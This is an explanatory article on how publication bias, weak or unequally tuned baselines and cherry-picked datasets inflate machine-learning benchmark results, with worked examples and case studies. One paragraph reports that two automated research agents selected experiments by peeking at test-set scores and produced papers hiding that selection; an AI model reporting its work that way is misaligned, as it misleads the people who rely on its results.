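# Publication bias and hyperparameter sensitivity in machine-learning benchmark comparisons

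## What a benchmark comparison measures and how it is distorted

A machine-learning benchmark is a fixed dataset or set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare methods. For example, someone who proposes a new way of recognising objects in photographs runs it on a benchmark that others have used and compares the scores. Public collections of datasets and government-sponsored challenges spread the practice in the 1980s, and most empirical papers in the field now depend on it.

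Either of two habits can make a useless method look like an improvement in such comparisons. Researchers report favourable results more often than unfavourable ones. They also often carefully adjust the settings that affect a method's score for their own method, but leave them alone for its rivals.

### From an idea to a claim

Suppose researchers want a program to tell cats from dogs. They split their labelled photographs into a training set, a validation set and a test set. During training, the program adjusts its parameters, the numbers that turn a picture into an answer, until its answers fit the training labels. The researchers must choose other settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts. These include the learning rate (the size of the step by which training changes the parameters), the size of the model and how long to train. A poor choice can make a good method perform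 badly, so the researchers train the model several times under different settings, score each version on the validation set and keep the best. The tuning budget is the number of settings they try, or the computing time they spend trying them. They then run the chosen version on the test set, whose photographs they haven't used for training or for choosing settings. The score is the share of these photographs it classifies correctly.

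The claim that a new method is better rests on the difference between its benchmark score and that of an existing method, the baseline. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) sorted the failures reported in 107 survey papers from across machine learning into two kinds. Failures of internal validity make the comparison unsound on the benchmark itself, while failures of external validity mean that an advantage found in a sound comparison does not carry over to other data or to real use. Badly tuned baselines are an internal failure, and they matter because the differences between scores are often tiny. On one machine-translation dataset, first and second place were 0.14 points apart on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, while choices in computing BLEU that papers often leave unstated could change a score by as much as 1.8 points.

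### Missing results and weak baselines

Publication bias occurs when studies with favourable results are published more often than others. For example, a researcher who finds that a new method performs worse than the baseline may not write up the result, or may write it up and have the paper rejected. Outcome reporting bias occurs within a published study, such as when researchers test a method on eight datasets but report only the five with good results.

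Medical researchers have studied both for decades, and Dwan, Gamble and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias*, make the same distinction between study-level and outcome-level problems. The Catalog of Bias, a reference site on bias in medical research, lists the usual ways of reporting outcomes selectively. Authors leave out an unfavourable outcome, add a new one after seeing the data, publish only part of what they analysed, or demote the main outcome to a secondary one when the result is disappointing. Medical researchers can measure this because clinical trials have protocols, which anyone who obtains them can compare with the publications. Dwan and colleagues report that in such comparisons, 40 to 62% of studies had at least one main outcome that had been changed, introduced or omitted. Three studies found that statistically significant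 outcomes had 2.2 to 4.7 times the odds of being fully reported. Machine-learning experiments seldom have a protocol, so the same check is rarely possible.

A baseline is weak when it scores lower than it could have because the researchers tuned it badly, ran it badly or chose a poor one to begin with. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024), which examines the use of machine learning in physics, treats weak baselines separately from reporting biases. The distinction matters because a paper can include every run and still mislead if nobody tuned the baseline properly. Publishing the missing studies or table rows would undo a reporting bias, but correcting a weak baseline requires a new experiment.

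These distortions can arise without dishonesty. A researcher makes many choices about data, metrics, settings and analysis after seeing some results. Methodologists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom. If each one slightly favours a flattering result, the combined effect can be large.

### The best of several noisy scores

A test score is an estimate of a method's true accuracy. If the true accuracy is p and the test set has m randomly drawn items, the score's standard error, or typical distance from p, is √(p(1−p)/m). The score also varies when training is repeated with a new data split or a new seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run.

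Take n methods that are all equally good, and let their scores scatter around the common truth in a normal distribution. The highest of the n scores will on average lie above the truth, by m(n) standard deviations, where

m(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx.

Here φ(x) is the normal density at x, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the other n−1 draws all fall below x. The factor n appears because any of the draws could be the largest. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general form for any rank. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on selection bias in randomised experiments, shows that no integral is necessary for two draws. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their absolute difference. The sum averages zero, and the absolute difference averages 2/√π, so the expected maximum is 1/√π, or 0.56. It grows slowly with the number of draws, to 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for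 twenty and 2.15 for 39.

Now suppose ten research groups each invent a method with a true accuracy of exactly 80%, the same as the baseline. Each group tests on its own 1,600 items, which gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,600) = 0.01, or one point. The highest of the ten scores is expected to be about 1.54 points too high. If only that group publishes, the literature gains a method with a reported accuracy of about 81.5%, and every number in the paper is correct. Significance tests offer limited protection, because if each group applies the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one of the ten methods passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If the winning method were tested on 1,600 new items, its expected score would be 80%.

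Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize the most. When the candidates are equally good, the one with the top score is the one with the largest error. Arbuzov (2026) uses the same calculation in *Decision System Engineering* to build a general model of selection by fallible judges.

### The best of twenty settings

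Tuning produces another kind of gap. Suppose again that a new method and a baseline are equally good, meaning that randomly chosen settings give both the same average score, with a standard deviation of two points between settings. The researchers try 20 settings of their own method and keep the best, but run the baseline once with a random setting. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Ignoring test noise, the new method therefore leads by an average of 1.87 × 2, or about 3.7 points.

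This lead survives retesting because the winning setting really is better than an average one, so anyone who reruns the two configurations will find about the same gap. But the comparison is unfair because only one side got the benefit of tuning. Trying 20 settings for the baseline would bring the expected gap to zero, so the lead doesn't support the claim that the new *method* is better. A gain from picking among noisy scores, by contrast, vanishes on retesting. Rerunning the published code on fresh data, which is what most people mean by a replication, can therefore expose a lucky score. It will confirm a lead that comes from unequal tuning, though, so checking for that requires retuning the baseline.

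Researchers more often use a baseline's default settings, or copy settings from an earlier paper, than pick one setting at random. Those settings may do better than a random one, or worse if they were chosen for different data. Trying ten random settings for the baseline instead of one would cut the expected gap from 3.7 points to 0.7. Because tuning can change the result this much, some researchers now report the expected score as a function of the tuning budget.

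Real comparisons usually mix luck with tuning. Arbuzov separates them using reliability, λ, the share of the variance in scores that reflects true quality. If the scores are normally distributed, a share λ of the winner's lead over the average is real and the rest is error. For the ten research groups λ was 0, and in the tuning example it was 1. If the settings in the tuning example still have a standard deviation of two points, but each score also has a standard error of one point, the variance is 4 from true quality and 1 from error. λ is then 0.8, and the scores have a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24 points. The best of 20 now lies 4.18 points above the average, of which 3.34 are real and 0.84 are luck.

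The separate test set is meant to remove those 0.84 points. If a researcher picks the setting on validation data and reports its score on test data, luck in the selection no longer inflates the reported score. The 3.34 points remain, and the comparison is still unfair to the baseline.

Such gains can be large. Liao and colleagues recount that in 2018 a collection of training tricks raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, an established image classifier, by four percentage points on the ImageNet benchmark, enough to overtake newer and supposedly better designs. They also report that most of the apparent progress in learning similarity between images disappeared when several studies compared methods under equal conditions, including an equal tuning budget.

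### Methods tested on the same items

The ten groups above each had their own test items, which is the worst case. On a real benchmark, all methods are usually tested on the same items, so the errors in their scores are correlated. An unlucky draw of hard items, for example, lowers every score. This shared error doesn't affect which score is highest. If the errors of every pair of methods have correlation ρ, the expected excess of the best score is multiplied by √(1−ρ). At ρ = 0.75 it halves, and the published 81.5% becomes roughly 80.8%.

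Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured the effect on a seven-billion-parameter language model under eight combinations of prompting and sampling settings. They ran each combination on 4,000 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, then simulated small evaluations by repeatedly drawing questions from those results. When all eight candidates shared the same 64 questions, the winner's score was on average 3.09 points above the true accuracy of the best candidate. When the 64 questions were divided so that each candidate had eight of its own, the gap rose to 18.87 points. Correlation between the candidates' scores explains only part of that difference, because a score on eight questions has a standard error 2.8 times as large as that of a score on 64. Still, sharing questions gave the smaller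 bias in all 220 pairs of designs that they could measure precisely.

The bias is also smaller when the candidates are not tied, because a worse candidate then needs enough luck to overtake a better one. Researchers have reused the test sets of ImageNet and other popular benchmarks for a decade or more, yet Liao and colleagues report that follow-up studies found little or no overfitting to them. This finding surprised many people in the field, and correlation and real differences between methods may partly explain it. However, sharing test items does not correct for unequal tuning.

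### A case with both faults

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found both faults in a comparison of their own. Their program, Orcetra, automatically searches for a good model and settings for a given table of data. They had run it against two established programs of the same type, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 datasets with a nominal limit of 60 seconds each. Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%. The p-value for the direct comparison between Orcetra and FLAML was 9.5 × 10⁻⁴⁶.

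Two mistakes contributed to this result. Orcetra scored every candidate model on the test set and reported the highest score, while its competitors selected models using training data and used the test set only once. Orcetra also checked the elapsed time only between candidates, so it ran for a median of 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. The tiny p-value did not rule out these problems, because a sign test over many datasets measures how consistently one side wins, and a bias that recurs on every dataset can produce consistent wins.

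Zhang and Zhao then repeated the comparison on 143 of the datasets, with a separate validation set, an externally imposed deadline and an equal share of the machine for each program. Orcetra's win rate on these datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its record against either rival no longer differed significantly from chance. To isolate the effect of picking candidates on the test set, they scored the same searches on 104 datasets both with and without this selection. It raised the win rate by 4.8 percentage points. The average gain in accuracy was 0.27 points, about a fifth of what they had predicted from a formula that treats the candidates' errors as independent, and the gain was exactly zero on two thirds of the classification datasets. They attribute most of the remaining fall in win rate to computing time. They inferred this by subtraction, because they introduced the deadline and the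 equal machine shares together, but it fits the arithmetic above, in which shared test items cancelled most of the luck but not the extra time.

### How the problems compound

A researcher whose method loses at first can try another setting. If half of the new method's possible settings beat the baseline, five settings chosen at random will include at least one win 31 times out of 32. The researcher then publishes the win and treats the earlier losses as debugging.

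The table shows this calculation for two equally good methods, with the same two-point spread between settings and no test noise. The last column shows the results if studies are published only when the new method wins.

| Settings tried: new method / baseline | Studies in which the new method wins | Average lead, all studies published | Average lead, only wins published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 50% | 0 points | 2.3 points |
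| 20 / 20 | 50% | 0 points | 1.2 points |
| 20 / 1 | 95% | 3.7 points | 4.0 points |

With equal tuning, publication bias alone can make a new method look better when it isn't. Tuning both methods carefully roughly halves this false advantage, because the best score from 20 settings varies less than the score from a single random setting. With unequal tuning, the new method wins in 20 studies out of 21, whatever the distribution of the scores, so there are few losses to suppress. Somebody who tracked down every unpublished study would still find about 20 wins for each loss and might conclude that the method works.

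*MetaLead* (2026), which presents a dataset of machine-learning results, reports that all earlier datasets of leaderboards (rankings of methods by score) keep only the best-performing results. Automated research systems can also favour the best results when choosing what to report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can run experiments and write the paper without human help. Both chose which experiments to report using an internal reward that had access to test-set results, and favoured runs with strong test scores even where the training or validation results were weak. The finished papers showed almost no sign of this selection. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for this and other methodological faults, it was right 51% of the time with the paper alone,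 about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time with the logs and code.

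## New classifiers judged by their own authors

A classifier is a program that assigns items to categories, for example tumour samples to types of cancer. By 2013 hundreds of papers had proposed new classifiers for data on gene activity, and nearly all reported that the new method beat the existing ones. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, argued that more than ten years of such results pointed to a fault in the comparisons. They counted how often a new method loses in the paper that introduces it.

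### Forty-three papers without a loser

They screened the titles of the 5,100 articles published between 2010 and 2012 in seven high-ranking journals in bioinformatics, computational statistics and machine learning. Fifty-nine dealt with supervised classification, in which a program learns from labelled examples. Of these, 55 compared at least two methods on real data. Forty-three of the 55 introduced a new method, and the other 12 only compared existing ones.

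None of the 43 papers reported that the new method performed worse than its rivals. Boulesteix and colleagues sorted the papers by their conclusions into three groups of similar size. The first group, which was slightly the largest, claimed better accuracy in general. The second claimed similar accuracy plus some other advantage, such as speed or better results in special cases. The third, roughly a third of the papers, reported similar accuracy and no particular advantage. Five of the 12 pure comparisons named no clear winner.

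Researchers refine a method before they publish it, so new methods should win more often than they lose even in an honest literature, but a complete absence of losses is harder to explain. If one new method in ten still lost in its authors' evaluation, and losing methods were published as easily as winning ones, 43 papers in a row without a loss would occur about 1% of the time (0.9⁴³). The count can't show whether authors shelved the losing methods, journals rejected them, or authors adjusted the comparison until the loss went away. It also covers only one topic in seven hand-picked journals, and the boundaries between the three groups are vague, as Boulesteix and colleagues admit.

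They suspected that much of the adjusting happens without intent to mislead. A researcher whose own method scores badly will look for a bug, but may accept a bad score from a rival method. Most of the 43 papers also presented several variants of the new method, which gave it several chances to outperform the others.

Boulesteix and colleagues compared this situation to a hypothetical one in which clinical journals published small early trials of new therapies but refused the large later ones. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* (Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier, 2017) develops the parallel between medical interventions and data analysis tools at more length. *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* (Boulesteix, 2015) compares datasets to patients, because a method needs testing on several datasets for the same reason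 that a drug needs testing on several people. The median comparison in the 2013 survey used five datasets, which in this analogy is a trial with five patients.

### Looking for the failures

In 2015 the survey's first author and two other Munich statisticians ran a pilot study to look for unpublished failures. They chose the question of whether a trained random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, can reveal which pairs of variables interact, as when a gene variant changes how well a drug works. It was a narrow question that many people seemed to have tried to answer but few had published on. The team searched the literature for published attempts, then emailed 67 researchers to ask what unpublished attempts they had made, how well these had worked and when they had given up. Twenty-eight replied, and 24 of them answered at least one question.

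The team did not estimate publication bias from these answers, and much of their report explains why this is hard. Their mailing list was mostly people who had published on random forests, so it was likely to miss anyone who had tried the idea and left the subject. People often drop a project after a few disappointing results, which leaves no finished study to count. Success is also harder to define than in a clinical trial, where the test is usually whether the treatment improved a measured outcome. A new algorithm may be more accurate on one kind of data but slower on all kinds and difficult to tune, and reasonable people will disagree about whether it worked.

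Even the definition of publication bias needed care, because successes can outnumber failures in print without any bias. Say 100 studies test sensible ideas, half of which work, and another 100 test senseless ideas, none of which work. A journal that accepts every study of a sensible idea and rejects the others, without looking at any results, will publish all 50 successes and only 50 of the 150 failures. The team therefore compared like with like. Let P stand for publication, S for apparent success, M for whether the method made sense beforehand and D for whether the study had a sound design. By their definition, the literature is free of bias when

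Pr(P | M, D, S) = Pr(P | M, D),

which means that among studies with equally sensible ideas and equally sound designs, success makes no difference to the chance of publication.

A flawed design, such as one that leaves out the strongest rival, makes apparent success more likely. An editor who favours successes will therefore tend to accept more flawed designs.

### How the methods did later

Researchers can avoid having to find unpublished studies by tracking published methods through later papers. In 2013, Boulesteix and colleagues noted that a paper introducing a method C often compares it with older methods A and B, and that its authors have little reason to care whether A or B does better. They warned that these authors may also not take much trouble over A or B. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues built a study on this idea in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced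 bioinformatic methods* (2021).

They studied methods for cleaning up the raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks at about 450,000 places in the human genome. From 27 papers they extracted pairs of methods that had been compared both in the paper introducing the newer method and in at least one later paper by people who had invented neither. Each pair acts as its own control. If newer methods really are better, they should win in both kinds of paper.

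Buchka and colleagues counted the results first by each paper's overall ranking and then by each separate evaluation within a paper. Ties count as half a win.

| Unit counted | Newer method ranked higher in the paper introducing it | Newer method ranked higher in later papers by others |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Separate evaluations | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

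If newer methods were no better than older ones, they would win half the time. Their margin above 50% fell from 44.7 percentage points to 14.3 in the count by papers, and from 33.2 to 11.2 in the count by evaluations. About a third of the margin remained in each count, so the newer methods were somewhat better on average, but they won far less often than in the papers that introduced them.

These figures are rough. Buchka and colleagues did not search the literature systematically, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers were which and expected to find bias. They recorded which method won but not by how much, so a method that went from a narrow win to a narrow loss counts the same as one that collapsed. The comparisons also overlap too much for ordinary confidence intervals. Still, a drop of 30 points is large, and the other count also fell, by 22 points.

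### Thirteen methods and 288 rankings

A method's rank can change a great deal even if nobody retunes or reruns anything. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* by reanalyzing the results of a benchmark that Herrmann and others had published in 2020. The benchmark compared 13 ways of predicting how long cancer patients survive, using 18 datasets that combine clinical records with several kinds of molecular measurement. Some of the same people worked on both studies, and in the reanalysis they examined what the ranking would have been if the original team had made other defensible choices.

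They varied four choices:

- **Datasets (nine options).** All 18, or only those above or below the median on one of four characteristics, such as the number of patients.
- **Metric (two options).** The integrated Brier score measures the squared error of predicted survival probabilities, so lower is better, and 0.25 corresponds to random prediction. The C-index measures how well a method orders patients by risk, and 0.5 corresponds to chance.
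- **Missing scores (four options).** Some methods crashed in some test rounds, and the team had to put something in the gaps.
- **Ranking rule (four options).** The mean score over datasets, the median score, the mean rank, or the number of datasets on which a method came first.

Together these give 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 rankings. Eight of the 13 methods came first at least once, and four more came second. Ten came last or tied for last at least once. The rankings were not pure noise, though, since the method Clinical Only came first or second in about half of them, and its worst rank was between 10 and 11.5.

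The benchmark included the Kaplan–Meier estimator as a reference point. It predicts the same survival curve for all patients, regardless of their characteristics. It ranked low in most of the 288 combinations, sometimes last or tied for last, but it came third in at least one.

The choice of metric can explain part of this range. Kaplan–Meier gives all patients the same risk, so any method that ranks them better than chance will beat it on the C-index. The Brier score also depends on calibration, meaning how closely predicted probabilities match how often the event happens. An average survival curve can be well calibrated, while a complicated model that has fitted noise in a small dataset may be less so.

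The rule for missing scores can then change the result again. Suppose Kaplan–Meier has a Brier score of 0.18 on some dataset, and a rival scores 0.17 whenever it runs but crashes in 30% of the test rounds.

| What fills the rival's gaps | Rival's score | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The average of its successful rounds | 0.170 | Rival |
| A value between that average and random prediction, worse the more often it crashes | 0.177 | Rival |
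| The score of random prediction, 0.25 | 0.194 | Kaplan–Meier |
| The average if it crashes in up to 20% of rounds, otherwise 0.25 | 0.194 | Kaplan–Meier |

The ranking rule matters as well. If the rival does well on most datasets but terribly on one, its mean score can fall below Kaplan–Meier's. Ranking methods by their number of first places makes that one bad result count for little, and Kaplan–Meier ranks lower because it will seldom be the best method on any dataset. Someone who wanted to show that molecular data add little to survival prediction could make each of these choices in Kaplan–Meier's favour and defend them all in print.

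Few researchers would try all 288 combinations, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated someone who starts from the original choices and changes one at a time, keeping whichever option helps a favourite method most. This person starts with the choices that feel least serious, first the rule for missing scores and then the ranking rule, before changing the metric and the datasets. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best rank across all 288 combinations this way, and three more came within one place of it. Eleven of the 13 needed at most two changes.

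The choice of metric and datasets affected the rankings most, and rankings based on fewer datasets varied more. Choosing a favourable subset from a large public archive is a separate problem. These results come from one benchmark, where many methods scored almost the same, so a small change could move a method several places. Significance tests or the sizes of the gaps would have shown less dramatic changes than ranks do. Rankings would presumably be harder to manipulate on a benchmark with clear differences between methods.

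### Neutral comparison studies and their limits

In 2013, Boulesteix and colleagues proposed neutral comparison studies as a remedy. The main purpose of such a study must be the comparison, and its authors must be reasonably neutral, so someone who published one of the methods six months earlier would be a doubtful choice. They must also choose the datasets, methods and criteria rationally. Later definitions add that the authors should be about equally familiar with all the methods. Comparisons in papers that introduce a method would then count only as illustrations. Neutral studies would also provide a place to report failed methods. Most ideas fail, and nobody wants a separate paper on each, but a large comparison can include a failed method as a single row.

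Herrmann's benchmark compared existing methods, but its ranking still depended heavily on the options chosen, so neutrality alone does not remove researcher degrees of freedom. Nießl and colleagues recommend practices from clinical research, such as hiding the methods' names until the analysis is finished. Researchers can also fix their choices in advance, or have a journal accept the plan before the results exist. If several choices are reasonable, they can report the rankings under each.

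Neutral authors may also run a method badly. Boulesteix and colleagues advised them to set hyperparameters by standard practice, which is fair in one sense but tends to favor methods with good defaults over those that need careful tuning. When a method does worse for other researchers than for its inventors, the inventors may have exaggerated its performance, or the other researchers may not have known how to use it.

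*Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods* (Sauer, 2025) defines optimistic bias as a systematic departure, in the direction the researchers hoped for, from what neutral researchers would have concluded about the same question. (Sauer led the reanalysis described above under her earlier name, Nießl.) A worse result in a later study is therefore weak evidence of bias, because it has at least two other possible explanations. The researchers may differ in expertise, or the later study may have asked a different question, for instance by using data for which the inventors never intended the method. Papers rarely specify which kinds of data their claims cover, so readers often can't tell whether a later study was a fair test.

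A proper test would have several neutral teams repeat the original comparison, each as skilled in every method as the original authors. Sauer considers this hardly feasible, partly because people who know a method well tend to like it.

Sauer and her co-authors tried a smaller version in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022). They took two pairs of methods, one for finding subtypes of cancer and one for detecting genes whose activity differs between groups. For each method, they first reproduced the evaluation in the paper that introduced it, then tested it with the datasets, competing methods and criteria from the other paper in the pair. Using published designs by other people left them less room to favour any method. Three of the four methods did worse on the other paper's design. Bias could explain this, but so could a mismatch between a method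 and the data someone else chose, and four methods are too few to separate the two explanations.

Direct admissions are rare, but Sauer found one. The developers of MBCdeg, one of the four methods, wrote in the preprint of a later comment that they had claimed high performance for it "simply because a new method needs to have some merits" to get published. The final version of the comment omits this sentence.

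The drop that Buchka and colleagues measured is thus probably due to a mixture of favourable reporting, lost expertise and changed conditions, in unknown proportions. Whatever the cause, the later comparisons are usually a better guide to the performance users can expect, because most users, like the researchers who ran those comparisons, did not invent the method.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

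The older surveys describe the literature of their time, so they don't show how often new methods lose in papers published today. Recent work mostly takes the problem as given and examines how to organise comparisons differently. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) argues that an evaluation in the paper introducing a method should, with few exceptions, count as provisional. It gives two reasons, which apply even to well-intentioned researchers. Nobody yet knows enough about a new method to plan a proper confirmatory test, and what researchers learn from watching the method perform during development influences the published evaluation.

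*Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) proposes keeping the main evaluation of a new method out of the paper that introduces it. Authors could still run simulations to check that their method works and find where it fails, much like an early-phase trial. Stronger claims would rest on a shared, growing collection of simulated tests. Every method would run on every test, regardless of which was added first, so inventors would not choose the tests for their own methods. The prototype covers statistical methods that correct for publication bias. It reuses previously published simulations, so it inherits any weaknesses they had.

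The problem also affects language models, where a "method" may be a model together with its prompts and other settings. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulates two systems with identical true accuracy on 500 questions. One system's reported score is the best of three candidate versions, and the other's is the best of up to 50. With a true accuracy of about 60%, the standard error is 2.2 points, so if the errors are independent, the best of three should score about 1.9 points too high and the best of 50 about 4.9. The system with more versions therefore appears to lead by about three points. Choosing versions on one part of the questions and scoring them on another, over repeated splits, kept the error within 0.4 points regardless of the number of versions.

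Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critical assessment in the age of AI*, argue that benchmarks in computational biology should be long-lived community infrastructure, not by-products of individual papers. They report that at least two journals have created article types or collections for benchmarking, which addresses part of the 2013 complaint. Their main model is the blind challenge. In CASP, a long-running contest to predict the shapes of proteins, the organisers use proteins whose structures laboratories have recently worked out but not yet released. The developers run their own methods, so nobody can blame a poor score on someone else using a method badly, but they don't choose the test data or the metric.

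However, challenges don't equalise effort, because a team with more computing time can still tune more. If teams may submit repeatedly, they can also use the scores they get back to fit their methods to the hidden answers. The DREAM challenges, another series in biology, limit the number of submissions for this reason. Schwartz and colleagues think large pretrained models make it harder to guarantee that the test data are hidden, because developers who build on such a model may not know what data went into it.

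## The UCR time series archive

A time series is an ordered sequence of measurements, such as the voltage of a heartbeat or a household's electricity use over a day. Time series classification sorts such series into categories. In the 1990s, the field's first decade, most papers tested their method on a single artificial dataset that the researchers had made themselves, so nobody could compare results across papers. Eamonn Keogh and a colleague at the University of California, Riverside (UCR) therefore put 16 datasets online in 2002. The archive grew to 45 datasets, then to 85 in 2015 and 128 in 2018, and at least a thousand papers have used some part of it.

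*The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018), written by the archive's curators, describes the 2018 version and how researchers had misused earlier ones. The curators gave each dataset a fixed split into training and test series so that anyone who reran a deterministic method would get exactly the published score, and a mismatch would point to a bug. They also publish the scores of three baseline nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new series the label of the most similar training series. The three differ only in how they measure similarity.

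In the cancer-survival benchmark, rankings based on fewer datasets varied more, so a large archive should make rankings more stable. It also gives researchers more datasets to choose from.

### The warping window

The simplest baseline uses Euclidean distance. For two series a and b of length L, this is the square root of Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)², so it compares points at the same position. The series a = (0, 0, 5, 0) and b = (0, 5, 0, 0) have the same shape, with peaks one step apart, but the sum is 25 + 25 = 50.

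Dynamic time warping (DTW) lets a point in one series match an earlier or later point in the other. It fills in a grid, where D(i, j) is the lowest cost of aligning the first i points of a with the first j points of b:

D(i, j) = (aᵢ − bⱼ)² + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}.

The minimum is the smallest total among the three ways to reach this pair of points, which are moving one step along a, along b or along both. The DTW distance is the square root of D(L, L). In the example it is zero, because the two peaks can be matched with each other and each remaining point with a zero.

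DTW has one hyperparameter, the warping window w, which is a percentage of the series' length. Points i and j may match only if they are at most that far apart. At w = 0 every point must match its counterpart, which gives Euclidean distance again, and at w = 100% there is no limit. The example needs w = 25%, or one step out of four. But if two classes differ only in whether a peak comes early or late, unlimited warping makes them look alike. The second baseline uses DTW with no limit, and the third uses a tuned window.

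The curators tune w by leave-one-out validation on the training set. For each w from 0 to 100% in steps of one percentage point, they take out one training series at a time, classify it by its nearest neighbour among the others and count the mistakes. They keep the w with the fewest mistakes, or the smallest such w if several tie. This usually works, but it can fail when the training set is very small. The Beef dataset, for example, has 30 training series, so one mistake changes the training error by 3.3 percentage points.

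Dau, Silva and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing dynamic time warping's window width for time series data mining applications*, studied such failures. On GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, leave-one-out validation chose w = 0, while w = 2% would have cut the test error by six points. On DiatomSizeReduction it also chose w = 0, while w = 13% would have cut the error by 3.27 points. Copying a window from similar data doesn't solve the problem, because the best w also depends on the number of series. Small datasets tend to need wider windows, since a new series is less likely to have a close match in the training set. By their estimate, at least four hundred papers had tuned w with roughly this kind of validation or compared a new method with the archive's published scores, so a badly chosen window could weaken the baseline in many papers at once.

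Dau and colleagues then looked at improvements that other researchers had reported. One new method had roughly halved the error on GunPoint, to 4.7%, but DTW with a better window reaches 2.7%. Another had reduced the error on Lightning2 to 13.1%, where DTW can reach 8.2%. These comparisons are unfair to the new methods, because the DTW windows were chosen for their accuracy on the test data. Each gap also amounts to only three test series, out of 150 for GunPoint and 61 for Lightning2. The examples show that DTW had room to improve, but a researcher with only the training data might not have found those windows. Dau and colleagues therefore proposed a better way to tune w from small training sets, which repeatedly resamples the training series and fills the gaps with synthetic ones. The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant.

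### Twenty wins out of twenty

To show how the choice of datasets can affect a comparison, the archive's curators, Dau and colleagues, wrote a passage from an imaginary paper. It introduces a distance measure called FQT and compares it with Euclidean distance on 20 datasets from the archive, using the same splits and nearest-neighbour classifier for both. FQT has the lower error on all 20. On CBF, a dataset of simulated shapes, its error is 0.080, compared with 0.148 for Euclidean distance.

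All the numbers are real. FQT, or "first quarter truncation", throws away the first 25% of every series and computes the Euclidean distance on the rest.

The archive had 85 datasets at the time. If a win means cutting the error by at least one percentage point, FQT wins on 19 of them and loses or draws on 66. All 19 wins are in the imaginary paper's table, along with one dataset where the error fell by 0.8 points. The losses are generally larger than the wins, and on MedicalImages the error rises by 23 points.

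A random selection of 20 datasets would contain four or five of the 19 wins on average. There are about 10¹⁹ ways to choose 20 datasets out of 85, which gives researchers an unusual amount of freedom. A significance test on the chosen datasets would not reveal the selection, because it assumes that nobody looked at the results before choosing. For 20 wins out of 20, a sign test gives a p-value of about two in a million. Some of the wins are also very small. The error on BirdChicken falls from 0.45 to 0.40, but the dataset has only 20 test series, so FQT classified one more of them correctly.

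A reviewer would probably notice that deleting a quarter of the data is a silly idea. But many sophisticated methods could also do slightly better on a few datasets and much worse on most, and mathematical notation would make them look more plausible. The curators quote real papers that tested on 22 datasets, or on 48 of the 85, without a convincing explanation for the choice. They don't accuse anyone of cheating, but they object that an outsider can't tell whether the researchers chose the datasets before or after seeing the results.

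From about 2006 to 2011, researchers who wanted the data had to promise informally to test on all of it. Some broke the promise, and the curators suspect that a few of them didn't cite the archive, to avoid drawing attention to this. The 2018 paper instead asks researchers who test on only some of the datasets to explain why. It praises one team for explaining that it used 17 datasets because they were small and its algorithm was slow. Lack of space is a poor excuse for leaving out results, since one scatter plot can show the results on any number of datasets.

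### Wavelets and plain averaging

Researchers can also test on every dataset, find a real improvement and be wrong about its cause. Many papers have reported better accuracy after converting series to wavelets, which describe a signal at several levels of detail. Researchers usually credit the gain to this "multi-resolution" view, but Dau and colleagues suspected that the wavelets were just smoothing out noise.

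They tested this with the Haar wavelet, the simplest kind. It stores a series as an overall average plus a set of differences, from coarse to fine. For the series (2, 4, 7, 9), the overall average is 5.5, and the coarsest difference shows that the first half averages 3 and the second half 8. The finer differences separate 2 from 4 and 7 from 9. Keeping only the first two coefficients leaves (3, 8), the same result as averaging neighbouring points. More generally, when the original length and the number of coefficients kept are both powers of two, distances between the shortened Haar series are the same as distances between series of block averages.

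On CBF, the nearest-neighbour classifier with Euclidean distance made these errors:

| Treatment of the series | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.148 |
| Haar wavelet, 32 coefficients | 0.05 |
| Averages of 32 equal blocks | 0.05 |
| Smoothing only | 0.055 |
| Smoothing, then either Haar or block averages | 0.057 |

The second and third rows have to agree because the two treatments are mathematically equivalent here. Block averages represent the series at only one level of detail, so having several levels cannot explain the gain. As an additional check, the last two rows show that wavelets don't help on data that is already smooth, where they should still help if they did something besides smoothing.

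CBF is a favourable example because it consists of simple shapes with added noise, which is what averaging removes best. It doesn't show how many of the wavelet papers made this mistake. The curators offer some further evidence, reporting that one team went back to its own wavelet method and found it not significantly better than simple smoothing. The curators believe that a fair number of the several hundred papers that beat the archive's baselines have similar problems, but this is a guess.

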